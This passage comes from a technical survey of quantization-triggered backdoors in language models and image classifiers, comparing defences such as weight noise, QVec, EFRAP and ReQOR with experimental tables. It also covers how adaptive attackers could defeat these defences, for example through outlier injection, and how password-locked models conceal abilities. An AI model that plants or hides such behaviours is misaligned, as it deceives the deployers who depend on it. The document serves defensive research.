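Noise helped three of the four models, but the result could depend heavily on the random draw of noise. Noise did much worse against concealment that came from training. Two password-locked versions of Mistral scored about 16% with noise, but starting the answer for them raised their scores to 57% and 50%. Two other versions, trained with a technique called circuit-breaking, scored 0.0% and 0.1% with noise.

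Niyigaba and colleagues could also tune each method, including the strength of the noise, on 400 questions with known answers. A deployer who doesn't know what a model might be hiding has no such answers, and the step size determines the strength of the dither noise. So if dithered copies show no hidden ability, that is weak evidence that there is none, especially when the attacker has trained the concealment into the weights.

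In these experiments, Qwen3-32B scored higher under noise, which fits the definition of a behaviour that noise switches on. Such noise-conditioned behaviour therefore does occur in large trained models, at least by accident and when a prompt has suppressed the ability, though nobody appears to have built it in on purpose.

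## Experiments with noise and altered rounding

Adding enough random noise to the weights stops most published attacks on language models. In the experiments that show this, researchers added independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight, then rounded to the nearest allowed value as usual. This amounts to non-subtractive Gaussian dither whose width does not depend on the rounding step. The two papers by Egashira and colleagues and the later comparison by Seo and colleagues do not test stochastic rounding or subtractive dither as a defence. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) compares several defences but assumes deterministic rounding and explicitly excludes stochastic quantization. The attackers in the experiments below prepared their models for ordinary rounding and did not expect any defence.

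### How much noise stops an attack

Hua Ma and colleagues found in 2023 that perturbing the weights of small image classifiers before quantization could disable their hidden behaviours. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues tried the same on a version of Phi-2 that had been tampered with so that it wrote secure code at full precision but mostly insecure code at 8 bits.

| Noise σ | Secure code at full precision | Secure code at 8 bits | Programming test at 8 bits |
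|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% |

At σ = 0.001 the attack disappeared. The quantized model's programming score also rose by about four points, so the noise seems to have undone some incidental damage from the tampering. At σ = 0.01 the model could hardly program any more, and its 98.8% security score means little. The evaluation computes the share of secure programs only among those that parse, so a broken model can get a perfect score. In the 2025 experiments in *Mind the Gap*, both models tested scored 100% for security and zero for programming at that noise level.

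Noise restores the behaviour of the full-precision model that the attacker published, which may differ from the behaviour of the model the attacker started with. The original Phi-2 wrote secure code 78.2% of the time and the tampered full-precision version 98.0%, so in this case the difference favours the deployer.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues repeated the test on two other models and several formats, with a separately tampered model for each format. The table gives the share of secure code after quantization.

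| Model and format | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 | Full precision, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LLM.int8() | 5.5% | 23.2% | 83.4% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NF4 | 3.3% | 28.1% | 85.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit GGUF | 9.1% | 18.3% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 6-bit GGUF | 9.5% | 21.4% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2-bit GGUF | 19.9% | 79.7% | 75.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GGUF | 20.0% | 84.1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
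| Llama-3.1-8B, 6-bit GGUF | 19.0% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 100.0% |

Qwen needed noise of σ = 0.001, while for Llama σ = 0.0001 was enough to bring every format above the untampered model's 71.5%. The larger noise lowered the programming score of Llama's 6-bit version from 37.8% to 34.3%. The right amount of noise therefore differed much more between the two models than between formats.

Seo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on the four small language models and three attacks mentioned in the first section. They tested three harmful behaviours per attack, for a total of 36 cases, and averaged the attack success rate in each case over 8-bit, NF4 and FP4 quantization. Without a defence, the average rate was above 10% in all 36.

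With noise of σ = 0.0001, the attack success rate stayed above 10% in seven cases. In the worst, Qwen2.5-1.5B still complied with 47.56% of harmful requests after the attack from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*. With σ = 0.001, only one case remained above 10%, at 10.89%, but three of the four models scored 0.4 to 2.7 points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, than their undefended quantized versions. At σ = 0.01, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing.

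The effect also differs between formats, which the averages do not show. For one attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, noise with σ = 0.0001 reduced compliance with harmful requests from 79% to 11% at 8 bits and from 81% to 18% under NF4, but only from 74% to 47% under FP4. This is expected if coarser formats need more noise. However, the 2024 brand-name attack on the same model does not show this pattern, with 4% remaining at 8 bits, 9% under NF4 and 4% under FP4.

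These figures come from very few draws of the noise. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments at least three times and report averages, while the other papers give a single figure for each setting. By the counting argument from the previous section, if three draws all pass a test, the failure rate per draw could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The number of prompts also limits precision. Each of Seo and colleagues' averages covers 450 prompts, so even a measured rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.

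### A rough check against dither theory

The theory of dither suggests how much noise an attack should survive. If the deployer adds noise u before nearest rounding, the average error at a weight w becomes the average of the sawtooth described earlier over the positions w + u. This averaging flattens the sawtooth. A sawtooth is a sum of smooth waves with periods Δ, Δ/2, Δ/3 and so on, and noise multiplies each wave by the dither's characteristic function at the matching frequency. For Gaussian noise, the factor on the main wave is

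exp(−2π²σ²/Δ²).

The attacker controls the average error when the factor is near 1 and loses that control as the factor approaches zero. The shorter waves shrink faster because the factor on the kth wave is the main factor raised to the power k².

For the tampered Phi-2, Egashira and colleagues report intervals with a mean width of 0.00075. With this width as Δ, the factor is 0.70 at σ = 0.0001, so about 70% of the main wave remains. At σ = 0.001 the factor is below 10⁻¹⁵. This agrees well with the measurements, in which the smaller noise left most of the attack in place and the larger noise removed it. The check is rough because a single mean replaces millions of different widths. At σ = 0.0001, a weight whose step is half the mean keeps 25% of the main wave, and one whose step is twice the mean keeps 92%.

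Qwen2.5-3B provides a harder test, because *Mind the Gap* gives its interval widths for two formats.

| Format | Mean interval width | σ | Factor on the main wave | Secure code without noise | Secure code with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 0.00068 | 0.0001 | 0.65 | 5.5% | 23.2% |
| LLM.int8() | 0.00068 | 0.001 | Practically zero | 5.5% | 83.4% |
| NF4 | 0.00701 | 0.0001 | 0.996 | 3.3% | 28.1% |
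| NF4 | 0.00701 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 3.3% | 85.2% |

The 8-bit results resemble those for Phi-2, but the NF4 results contradict the formula. NF4's intervals are ten times wider than those at 8 bits, so noise with σ = 0.001 should have left most of the attack intact, much as σ = 0.0001 did at 8 bits, but it raised the share of secure code to slightly above the full-precision level. Even σ = 0.0001, which hardly changes the main wave, helped as much under NF4 as at 8 bits.

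A likely reason is that the weights that matter are not spread evenly across their rounding steps. If the scales stay the same, the quantized harmful model differs from a quantized harmless one only where fine-tuning has moved a weight across a rounding boundary. Fine-tuning changes each weight only a little, so such a weight tends to stay close to that boundary. If it sits exactly on the boundary, any noise makes it equally likely to round up or down, however wide the step is. The noise would then have to match how far the attacker's training moved the weights, rather than the width of the step.

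This explanation would also fit the difference between the two models in *Mind the Gap*. Egashira and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training, five times higher for Qwen than for Llama, and Qwen needed about ten times as much noise. But the models differ in many other ways, and no experiment has separated these causes. If the explanation is right, the threshold depends partly on how the attacker trained the model, so a noise level that disarmed published attacks may not disarm new ones.

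Noise can also disrupt GGUF attacks by changing the scales. To keep the scales stable, Egashira and colleagues froze the weights that largely determine them while training the harmful behaviour away at full precision. A 4-bit Llama model then mentioned the brand name in 78.1% of its answers, compared with 4.7% when those weights were free to move. For Qwen, the figures were 59.9% and 23.7%. Noise added to every weight disturbs these weights too, so part of its effect on GGUF attacks may come from shifted scales rather than from changes in how individual weights are rounded.

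### Choosing the noise without seeing the attack

Egashira and colleagues found their best noise levels by trying several and measuring how much insecure code remained. They call a method for choosing the level in advance crucial future work. Seo and colleagues likewise class Gaussian noise as a defence that needs feedback from the attack. A deployer who doesn't know which behaviour to look for cannot tune the noise this way.

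Dither theory offers a way to set the noise without feedback, by matching it to the step of each block. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a step reduces the main wave to 0.7% of its original size. For Phi-2 at 8 bits, that means σ of about 0.0004, well below the 0.001 that the model tolerated without visible harm. For Qwen2.5-3B under NF4, it means about 0.0035, between the 0.001 that worked and the 0.01 that destroyed the model. The experiments tested no value in between, so they do not show whether 4-bit models can tolerate the noise the theory requires. Uniform dither one step wide would require somewhat less noise.

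Using a single σ for the whole model is also crude. Blocks with small weights have small rounding steps and get more noise than necessary, while blocks with a large weight may get too little. Stochastic rounding and properly scaled dither adjust to each block automatically, which gives some reason to expect a better balance, but this has not been tested directly.

### Where noise fails on image classifiers

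The results on image classifiers are much less favourable. Yang and colleagues tested noise on three network designs and two image datasets, CIFAR10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used Hong and colleagues' attack and a version of the 2024 language-model attack adapted to images. In both attacks, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer only if it has been quantized and the image contains a trigger.

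The table shows the attack by Hong and colleagues at 4 bits. Each cell gives the accuracy on ordinary pictures, followed by the attack success rate.

| Network and pictures | No noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR10 | 87.4% / 96.6% | 88.5% / 77.1% | 82.6% / 74.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 92.7% / 97.5% | 92.9% / 96.6% | 84.7% / 97.3% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 57.1% / 99.0% | 55.4% / 99.2% | 14.1% / 83.2% |
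| MobileNetV2, CIFAR10 | 67.9% / 97.9% | 71.1% / 93.3% | 17.0% / 98.2% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 18.6% / 90.2% | 14.9% / 97.1% | 3.1% / 31.3% |

Noise failed in all five settings. The attack's success rate fell below 70% only once, in a network that by then classified 3.1% of ordinary pictures correctly. At 8 bits, results against the same attack were inconsistent. With σ = 0.001, its success rate fell to 4.9% for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet but stayed at 98.4% for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR10.

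Noise worked better against the adapted language-model attack. Noise with σ = 0.001 left success rates of 6% to 28% at 8 bits and 25% to 83% at 4 bits. The theory would predict this difference for a fixed amount of noise.

The attack by Hong and colleagues has two features that may help it survive. Its quantizer uses one scale for a whole layer, so a single large weight makes every step in the layer coarse. If the largest weight is 0.5, for example, the 4-bit step is about 0.07. Noise with σ = 0.001 then leaves 99.6% of the main wave, and even σ = 0.01 leaves 68%. Such a layer has no suitable noise level if the network breaks down before the noise approaches half a step. The quantizer also rounds the activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next. Noise in the weights does not randomize this rounding, so an attacker could still exploit it. The earlier theorems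 about weights do not cover the resulting error either.

More noise sometimes made the attack more successful. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, the adapted attack at 8 bits succeeded 6.8% of the time with σ = 0.001 but 43.1% of the time with σ = 0.01. The network still classified 89.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, so it had not simply stopped working. At 4 bits, the same increase in noise raised the success rate from 31.4% to 67.7%. This looks a little like noise-conditioned behaviour, but the published tables do not include the noisy networks' responses to the trigger at full precision, so it is impossible to tell from them whether noise or rounding was responsible.

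### Changing the rounding without randomness

A defender can also break up the aligned errors deliberately. *QVec*, a method by Yang and colleagues, quantizes the model and records how far each weight moved, δ = Q(W) − W. It then shifts the original weights slightly in the opposite direction, to W − αδ, where α sets the size of the shift, and quantizes them again.

In the tampered toy block from the first section, each of the seven free weights lies 0.04 below the allowed value it rounds to, and allowed values are 0.10 apart. With α = 0.3, QVec lowers each free weight by 0.012. The weight 0.36 becomes 0.348, which rounds down to 0.30 instead of up to 0.40. The other six also round down, so the total falls from 0.20 to −0.50 and the unwanted signal disappears. With α = 0.2, the shift is only 0.008, so no weight crosses a rounding boundary and the attack survives unchanged.

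On an even grid, QVec therefore has a simple effect. A weight with rounding error e ends up (1 + α)|e| away from its first allowed value, so it rounds to the neighbouring one if

|e| > Δ / (2(1 + α)).

For α = 0.3, these are the weights with errors above about 38% of a step, which would be 23% of all weights if weights were spread evenly. QVec reverses the roundings with the largest errors and leaves the rest unchanged. In the toy block it also overshoots, since the new total of −0.50 is further from the full-precision total of −0.08 than the harmful total of 0.20 was.

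Something similar may happen in real models. Yang and colleagues applied QVec to a tampered StarCoder-1B that wrote secure code 49% of the time at full precision and 2.7% at 8 bits. Gaussian noise raised the 8-bit rate to 48.4%, while QVec raised it to 77%. They present the higher rate as an advantage of QVec, which it is for security, but noise reproduced the full-precision model's behaviour more closely. In the two 4-bit formats, noise fell 10 to 16 percentage points short of the full-precision rate, and QVec exceeded it by 9 to 13.

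The direction of the correction matters. Yang and colleagues shuffled the entries of δ within each layer, which keeps the size of the correction but destroys its direction. The attack was then weakest at α of about 0.8, whereas the best values with the true δ were between 0.2 and 0.4. Random noise can therefore work as well, but it has to be larger.

Three other methods choose which roundings or weights to change in different ways:

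- **EFRAP**, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 for image classifiers, reverses selected roundings. It uses the rounding errors to decide which ones, and at the same time tries to preserve each layer's activations.
- **FlipGuard** modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors. Seo and colleagues tested it on the top 15%.
- **QuantGuard** treats the choice between rounding up and down as something to optimize, and adjusts it step by step using 1,000 harmless text samples.

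It makes sense to reverse the rounding of weights with large errors because doing so loses little accuracy. Reversal raises an error of 0.45Δ to only 0.55Δ, but it adds nearly a full step of error to a weight that was almost on an allowed value. An attacker who wants strongly aligned errors also has to rely on large ones.

On image classifiers, EFRAP worked in several cases where noise failed. Against the 4-bit attack by Hong and colleagues on MobileNetV2 and CIFAR10, it reduced the attack's success rate from 97.9% to 1.5% and raised accuracy from 67.9% to 85.1%. QVec reduced the success rate to 11.1% in the same test. For ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, the success rate was 2.9% with EFRAP, 1.3% with QVec and 99.2% with noise. EFRAP did worst against the 8-bit attack by Hong and colleagues on VGG13 and CIFAR10, where the success rate was 47.5%, about the same as with noise at σ = 0.001. Against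 the adapted language-model attack on MobileNetV2 and Tiny-ImageNet at 4 bits, the success rate with EFRAP was 38.6%, and accuracy fell from 32.6% to 19.5%. Seo and colleagues did not test EFRAP on language models. They point out that its designers built it for networks that process one fixed input, whereas a language model feeds each generated word back in, so differences can accumulate.

The table summarizes their 36 cases. The last column shows the change in MMLU score relative to the undefended quantized model, given as a range over the four models.

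| Defence | Cases with more than 10% attack success | Worst case | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 100% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.0001 | 7 | 47.6% | +0.5 to +2.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.001 | 1 | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | 0 | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| FlipGuard | 9 | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QuantGuard | 1 | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1 | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 |
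| ReQOR, all directions found | 1 | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

Plain noise at σ = 0.001 compares well with much more complex methods. QVec suppressed the attacks most completely but greatly reduced general knowledge. QuantGuard did extremely well in 35 cases but failed badly in one, where Gemma-2-2B still complied with 63% of harmful requests. The comparison is limited because Seo and colleagues fixed α for QVec, whereas its designers choose α separately for each model. Seo and colleagues also developed ReQOR, which has the best overall balance in their table, and QVec likewise does particularly well in the paper that introduced it.

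Several numbers in the last column are positive because the comparison is with an undefended tampered model that lost some of its general ability when it was quantized. The full-precision versions scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than the undefended quantized ones, so a defence that brings the model closer to full precision recovers part of that loss.

Methods that alter rounding without randomness are a weak basis for a guarantee, because the deployer's settings and any sample data fully determine the result. An attacker who knows them can compute the final model in advance, as with nearest rounding. Gaussian noise is less precise, but the attacker cannot predict it.

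### Restoring part of the full-precision computation

*ReQOR*, the method of Seo and colleagues, leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a small correction alongside them. It relies on the deployer still having the full-precision model, which behaves well in this kind of attack.

The deployer runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and lets it generate up to 16 tokens for each. At every layer that computes weighted sums, the deployer feeds the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions of the layer and records the difference between their outputs. Sharing the input keeps errors inherited from earlier layers out of this difference. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then finds the directions (particular combinations of the layer's outputs) in which the differences are largest.

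Let B be a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions. For an input z, written as a row of numbers, the repaired layer computes

quantized output + (full-precision output − quantized output) × BBᵀ.

Multiplying by BBᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. For every input, the repaired layer matches the full-precision layer exactly along those directions and behaves like the quantized layer in all others.

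The deployer can do this without keeping the full-precision weights. The two outputs differ by z multiplied by the difference between the two weight matrices, so the deployer can multiply the weight difference by B once and store the much smaller result. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 32 directions add about 262,000 numbers to the 16.8 million quantized weights. Across the four models, average memory use rose from 2.81 to 2.90 gibibytes with 32 directions. Restoring every direction found in the sample took 4.90 gibibytes, about half of what the 32-bit originals need.

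A few directions seem to account for most of the harmful behaviour. In three cases Seo and colleagues examined closely, the 32 leading directions reduced attack success to zero. The table compares them with 32 random directions and the 32 weakest.

| Attack | No repair | 32 leading directions | 32 random directions | 32 weakest directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.4% | 0% | 64.3% | 75.1% |
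| Refusals, Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 0% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2-2B | 88.9% | 0% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

In these cases, the leading direction alone was enough. This is consistent with aligned errors, which have to add up to a consistent change in a layer's output. Seo and colleagues found larger differences in tampered models than in untampered ones, with more of the total concentrated in a few directions.

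Methods that repair quantization errors to improve accuracy work similarly but may miss these directions. One such method, L²QER, left more than 10% attack success in 16 of the 36 cases with the same 32-direction budget. A related method, QERA, gives the same correction as ReQOR under certain conditions, including identical sample data. The choice of sample data can matter as much as the method. In one test with a single direction, QERA left 6.7% attack success when the sample data came from the full-precision model and none when it came from text that the quantized model generated.

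ReQOR comes closer to the second strength of guarantee than the other defences in the table, because part of each layer's output provably matches the original. But the proof does not cover every direction in the output, and the deployer finds the covered directions using harmless prompts. Dialogue, school mathematics and programming tasks all worked as sample data in the three cases above, which suggests that the harmful change was visible on almost any text. An attacker might be able to confine the change to inputs that no harmless sample contains. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to have little effect on harmless inputs.

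## Attackers who know the defence

The attackers in those experiments did not expect a defence. A guarantee has to hold against an attacker who knows the method, the format and every setting, but not the random numbers. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) uses the cryptography term "security by obscurity" for any defence that fails against such an attacker.

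Failed attacks by unprepared attackers prove little, as the history of GPTQ shows. Liu and Yan prepared each of their models for NF4, FP4 and LLM.int8() at once by keeping every weight where all three formats would round it as intended. In a small further test, the harmful act also appeared in 87% of cases under AWQ, a method they had not prepared for, because AWQ rounds each weight separately. It never appeared under GPTQ, where the rounding of one weight depends on its neighbours. But a different attack, in *Widening the Gap*, works on GPTQ, AWQ and the I-quants, another family of GGUF formats. Egashira and colleagues had already concluded from their GGUF attack that a complicated quantization scheme is not a sufficient defence.

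Attackers can also cope with some uncertainty about the format. Dardini and colleagues distinguish insiders, who know which quantizer the deployer will use, from outsiders, who can only target common defaults. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only a small add-on file for a trusted model and does not know the deployer's quantization settings. However, *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* argues that even minor changes to the quantization process can neutralize attacks that depend on training. That paper proposes a rival attack, which tampers with the quantization process itself, so it may overstate this weakness.

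Preparing for a few formats is much easier than preparing for every random draw. Suppose the attacker wants to adjust a weight without changing its rounded value under any of K draws of stochastic rounding. Each draw places the boundary between rounding up and down at random within the step, so on average the weight can move only within an interval of length 2Δ/(K + 1), where Δ is the step size. With one known draw, this is a full step, as under nearest rounding. With 99 draws, it is 2% of a step. The attacker therefore has to give up control of the exact rounded model and look for weights that produce the hidden behaviour under most draws.

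### Averaging over the randomness

Researchers have already tried randomness as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the error. Some defenders added random noise to the network or transformed the input at random, so that the gradient differed on every run. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes this as a form of "obfuscated gradients", along with defences that break the gradient or make it vanish.

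An attacker can respond by running the defence many times with fresh random numbers and averaging the gradients. Averaging 100 runs reduces the random part to a tenth of its size and leaves the part common to all the runs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and circumvented seven of them, using techniques for all three kinds of obfuscation.

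Later studies found the same weakness in other randomized defences. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested three defences that altered the input at random, and adaptive attacks defeated all of them. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a noisy image classifier kept about 40% accuracy or more when the attacker optimized against a single draw of the noise, but its accuracy could fall to 0% when the attacker used many draws.

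The number of possible draws is a poor measure of security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an input that works against a moderate number of random choices often works against new ones too. Attackers can also use the counting argument from the section on certificates. If a model misbehaves under all of 300 fresh draws, the attacker can say with 95% confidence that it will misbehave under at least 99% of future draws, however many draws are possible.

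*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds randomness "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a robust defence. Making the defences it studied deterministic did not reduce their robustness, so their protection came from something else. The same could be true of noise added before quantization. The noise stops attacks prepared for nearest rounding, but the deterministic methods EFRAP and QVec also stop many of them. Any change to the rounding may be enough to stop an attacker who has not prepared for it.

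However, the published weights in a precision-conditioned attack must behave well exactly as they are and misbehave under most random draws. Someone attacking an image classifier doesn't need the picture to be classified correctly without noise, so they can push it so far into the wrong class that noise makes no difference. Averaging helps an attacker search for weights that meet both conditions, but its success against image classifiers does not show that such weights exist.

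The attacker may not need the behaviour to appear in most draws, either. If it appears in 16% of draws, as the toy block's signal does under stochastic rounding, and 1,000 deployers each quantize the model with their own random numbers, about 160 of them get a misbehaving copy.

### Erasing weights with a wide step

The outlier injection attack in *Widening the Gap* does not depend on which way each weight rounds. One very large weight can make its block's step so wide that all the others round to zero. In the simple 4-bit format with integers from −7 to 7, any weight smaller than 1/14 of the largest rounds to zero. At 8 bits, the threshold falls to 1/254 of the largest.

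Seo and colleagues explain that this produces a hidden behaviour when most of the model has learned to misbehave but one part suppresses the misbehaviour at full precision. Quantization wipes out that part's weights, and the misbehaviour appears. The attacker only needs quantization to destroy a chosen part of the model, which takes much less exact control than arranging billions of rounding errors.

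Suppose the largest weight in a 4-bit block is 1.0, so that the step is 0.143, and another weight is 0.01. Several defences from the previous section leave the smaller weight at zero:

- Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 would have to exceed 0.061, or 61 standard deviations, to make it round to anything else.
- QVec with α = 0.3 moves it from 0.01 to 0.013, which still rounds to zero.
- QuantGuard can choose only between the neighbouring allowed values, 0 and 0.143.

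Full ReQOR repair can do better because it adds a high-precision correction alongside the quantized weights, so it is not limited to the values that quantization allows.

Seo and colleagues tested these defences on three models, each with a different harmful behaviour. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Model and behaviour | Format | No defence | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.001 | QVec | QuantGuard | ReQOR, 32 directions | ReQOR, full |
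|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, brand name | 8-bit | 96.0 | 78.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, brand name | NF4 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 55.3 | 86.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusals | 8-bit | 60.0 | 56.7 | 68.0 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusals | NF4 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusals | FP4 | 52.0 | 26.7 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
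| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests | 8-bit | 71.3 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests | NF4 | 66.0 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests | FP4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 28.7 | 1.3 |
| Average | | 68.17 | 58.67 | 65.58 | 69.42 | 6.92 | 0.33 |

The average leaves out a ninth case, Qwen2.5-3B under FP4, where the attack failed without any defence. Gaussian noise was one of the best defences against the earlier attacks, but here it helped substantially in only a few cases. It roughly halved unwanted refusals in Llama under FP4, which the arithmetic above does not explain. Perhaps the noise disturbed the harmful behaviour itself. Repairing 32 directions left much of the attack in place on the largest model, as one might expect when quantization has erased a whole matrix of weights.

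Full ReQOR repair almost eliminated the attack, and the repaired models scored slightly higher on MMLU than the undefended quantized ones (63.95% against 63.40%). But Seo and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat ReQOR.

How well QVec works depends heavily on the adaptive attack. Yang and colleagues tested it themselves against an attacker who planted large weights to widen the steps. On the language model Gemma-2B, the attacker's keyword appeared in 89.7% of answers without a defence and in 0.33% with QVec. They concluded that QVec withstands a reasonably strong adaptive attacker. But that attacker had added the large weights to an attack that still relied on the direction of rounding, which QVec corrects. An attack that relied on erasing weights still succeeded 65.58% of the time against QVec at a fixed setting.

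Planting large weights can also damage the model. On one image classifier, the same adaptive attack reduced 8-bit accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 pictures from 90.2% to 61.2%, because the quantizer uses a single scale for each layer. On Gemma-2B, the MMLU score fell only from 39.3% to 36.7%. Giving each small block of weights its own scale limits such damage, but it also lets an attacker confine the damage to one part of the model.

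### What random rounding would do to a wide step

Stochastic rounding would prevent a reliable collapse to zero. The weight of 0.01 lies 7% of the way from 0 to 0.143, so it rounds up in 7% of draws and its average stays at 0.01. But the standard deviation is 0.143 × √(0.07 × 0.93), or about 0.036, which is more than three times the weight. Stochastic rounding would therefore replace the predictable collapse with heavy noise in a block that the attacker chose. This is a calculation, not an experimental result.

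Under stochastic rounding, the rounded value of a positive weight w smaller than the step Δ has variance w(Δ − w). The next table assumes a block of 64 weights, one large and the other 63 of size 0.01. Nearest rounding sets all 63 to zero in every row.

| Largest weight | Step | Standard deviation, stochastic rounding | Standard deviation, subtractive dither | Chance that stochastic rounding sends all 63 to zero |
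|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.008 | Practically zero |
| 1.0 | 0.143 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 64% |

Subtractive dither has the stronger theoretical guarantee, but it adds more noise than stochastic rounding when the step is very wide. Its noise grows in proportion to the step, while stochastic rounding's noise grows roughly with the step's square root. As the largest weight in a block grows, stochastic rounding also becomes more like nearest rounding. In most blocks, all the small weights round to zero, and in the rest, an occasional small weight rounds to a value that is far too large.

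Whether the suppressing part of the model would still work depends on what it computes. Suppose a unit has 4,096 weights of size 0.01, all in blocks with a step of 0.143, and inputs of size 1. If every input has the same sign as its weight, the total is 41. Stochastic rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.3, which leaves the total largely intact, whereas nearest rounding would reduce it to zero. If the signs match only by chance, the total is typically about 0.64, which is lost in the same noise. The noise could also spread to later layers and damage the model's ordinary abilities, which would defeat the attack. Finding out which outcome is typical would require an experiment.

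Wide steps also make noise-conditioned behaviour easier to build. An attacker who controls each block's scale can make the noise heavy in the few blocks that contain the hidden mechanism, such as a unit that compares two equal weights, and light elsewhere. A theorem that guarantees zero average error does not rule this out, because it does not limit the step size.

### Keeping the step small

Rejecting every model with unusually large weights would also exclude legitimate ones, and a looser limit would still let an attacker use somewhat enlarged weights. Clipping large weights keeps the rounding step small but shrinks those weights by a predictable amount, and an attacker who knows the clipping rule can design the hidden behaviour around this error.

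Outlier channel splitting avoids that error by duplicating the input that the large weight multiplies and halving the weight in each copy. If the largest weight is 1.0, a weight of 0.01 still becomes zero after one round of splitting. Bringing the largest weight below 0.14 takes three rounds and eight copies.

Such methods were designed to preserve accuracy, and their record against attacks is discouraging. *Nearest Is Not Dearest* (2024), the paper that introduced EFRAP, notes that the attack by Hong and colleagues on image classifiers withstood several quantization techniques of this kind. But that attack did not depend on planted outliers, so the result is weak evidence about whether splitting would stop one that does.

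Random rotation is more promising in theory. QuIP and QuaRot, two methods for compressing language models, multiply the weights by an orthogonal matrix before rounding, which rotates each row without changing its length. Rotating the inputs to match leaves the full-precision layer's output unchanged. One convenient matrix randomly flips the signs of a row's d weights, then replaces each weight with a sum of all d, each added or subtracted, divided by √d. A weight of 1.0 in a row of 4,096 then changes each new weight by only 1/64, or about 0.016.

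For a row w that the attacker fixed before the deployer drew the signs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the size of each rotated weight v:

P(|v| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²d / (2‖w‖²)).

If the row contains one weight of 1.0 and 4,095 of size 0.01, its length ‖w‖ is 1.19. With at least 99% probability, no rotated weight in the row exceeds 0.097, so the 4-bit step is at most 0.014, compared with 0.143 without rotation. In a typical block of 64, the step would be about 0.006. Once the rotation is undone, the error from stochastic rounding would be about a quarter the size of a 0.01 weight, compared with more than three times its size without rotation.

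The attacker can respond by planting more large weights. With one weight of 1.0 in every block of 64, the row's length rises to 8 and the typical step after rotation is about 0.046. The error from stochastic rounding is then again almost twice as large as a weight of 0.01. But an ordinary row of 4,096 weights of 0.01 has a length of only 0.64, so the deployer could detect this attack by limiting the length of each row. Rotation and a limit work better together than either does alone. The deployer has to check only the length of each row, and a few isolated large weights in an honest model would do less harm.

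The deployer must draw the rotation at random after the attacker publishes the model. If the software always uses the same matrix, the attacker can plant the large weights in the rotated model and undo the rotation before publishing. The published weights would look ordinary, and the deployer's software would bring the outliers back. The attacker can also predict a rotation that the software computes from the model by a fixed procedure.

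This case for rotation is based on calculation. Seo and colleagues did not test a rotation method. *Widening the Gap* lists AWQ, GPTQ and the I-quants among its targets, but those methods do not rotate the weights.

### Attacks trained against altered rounding

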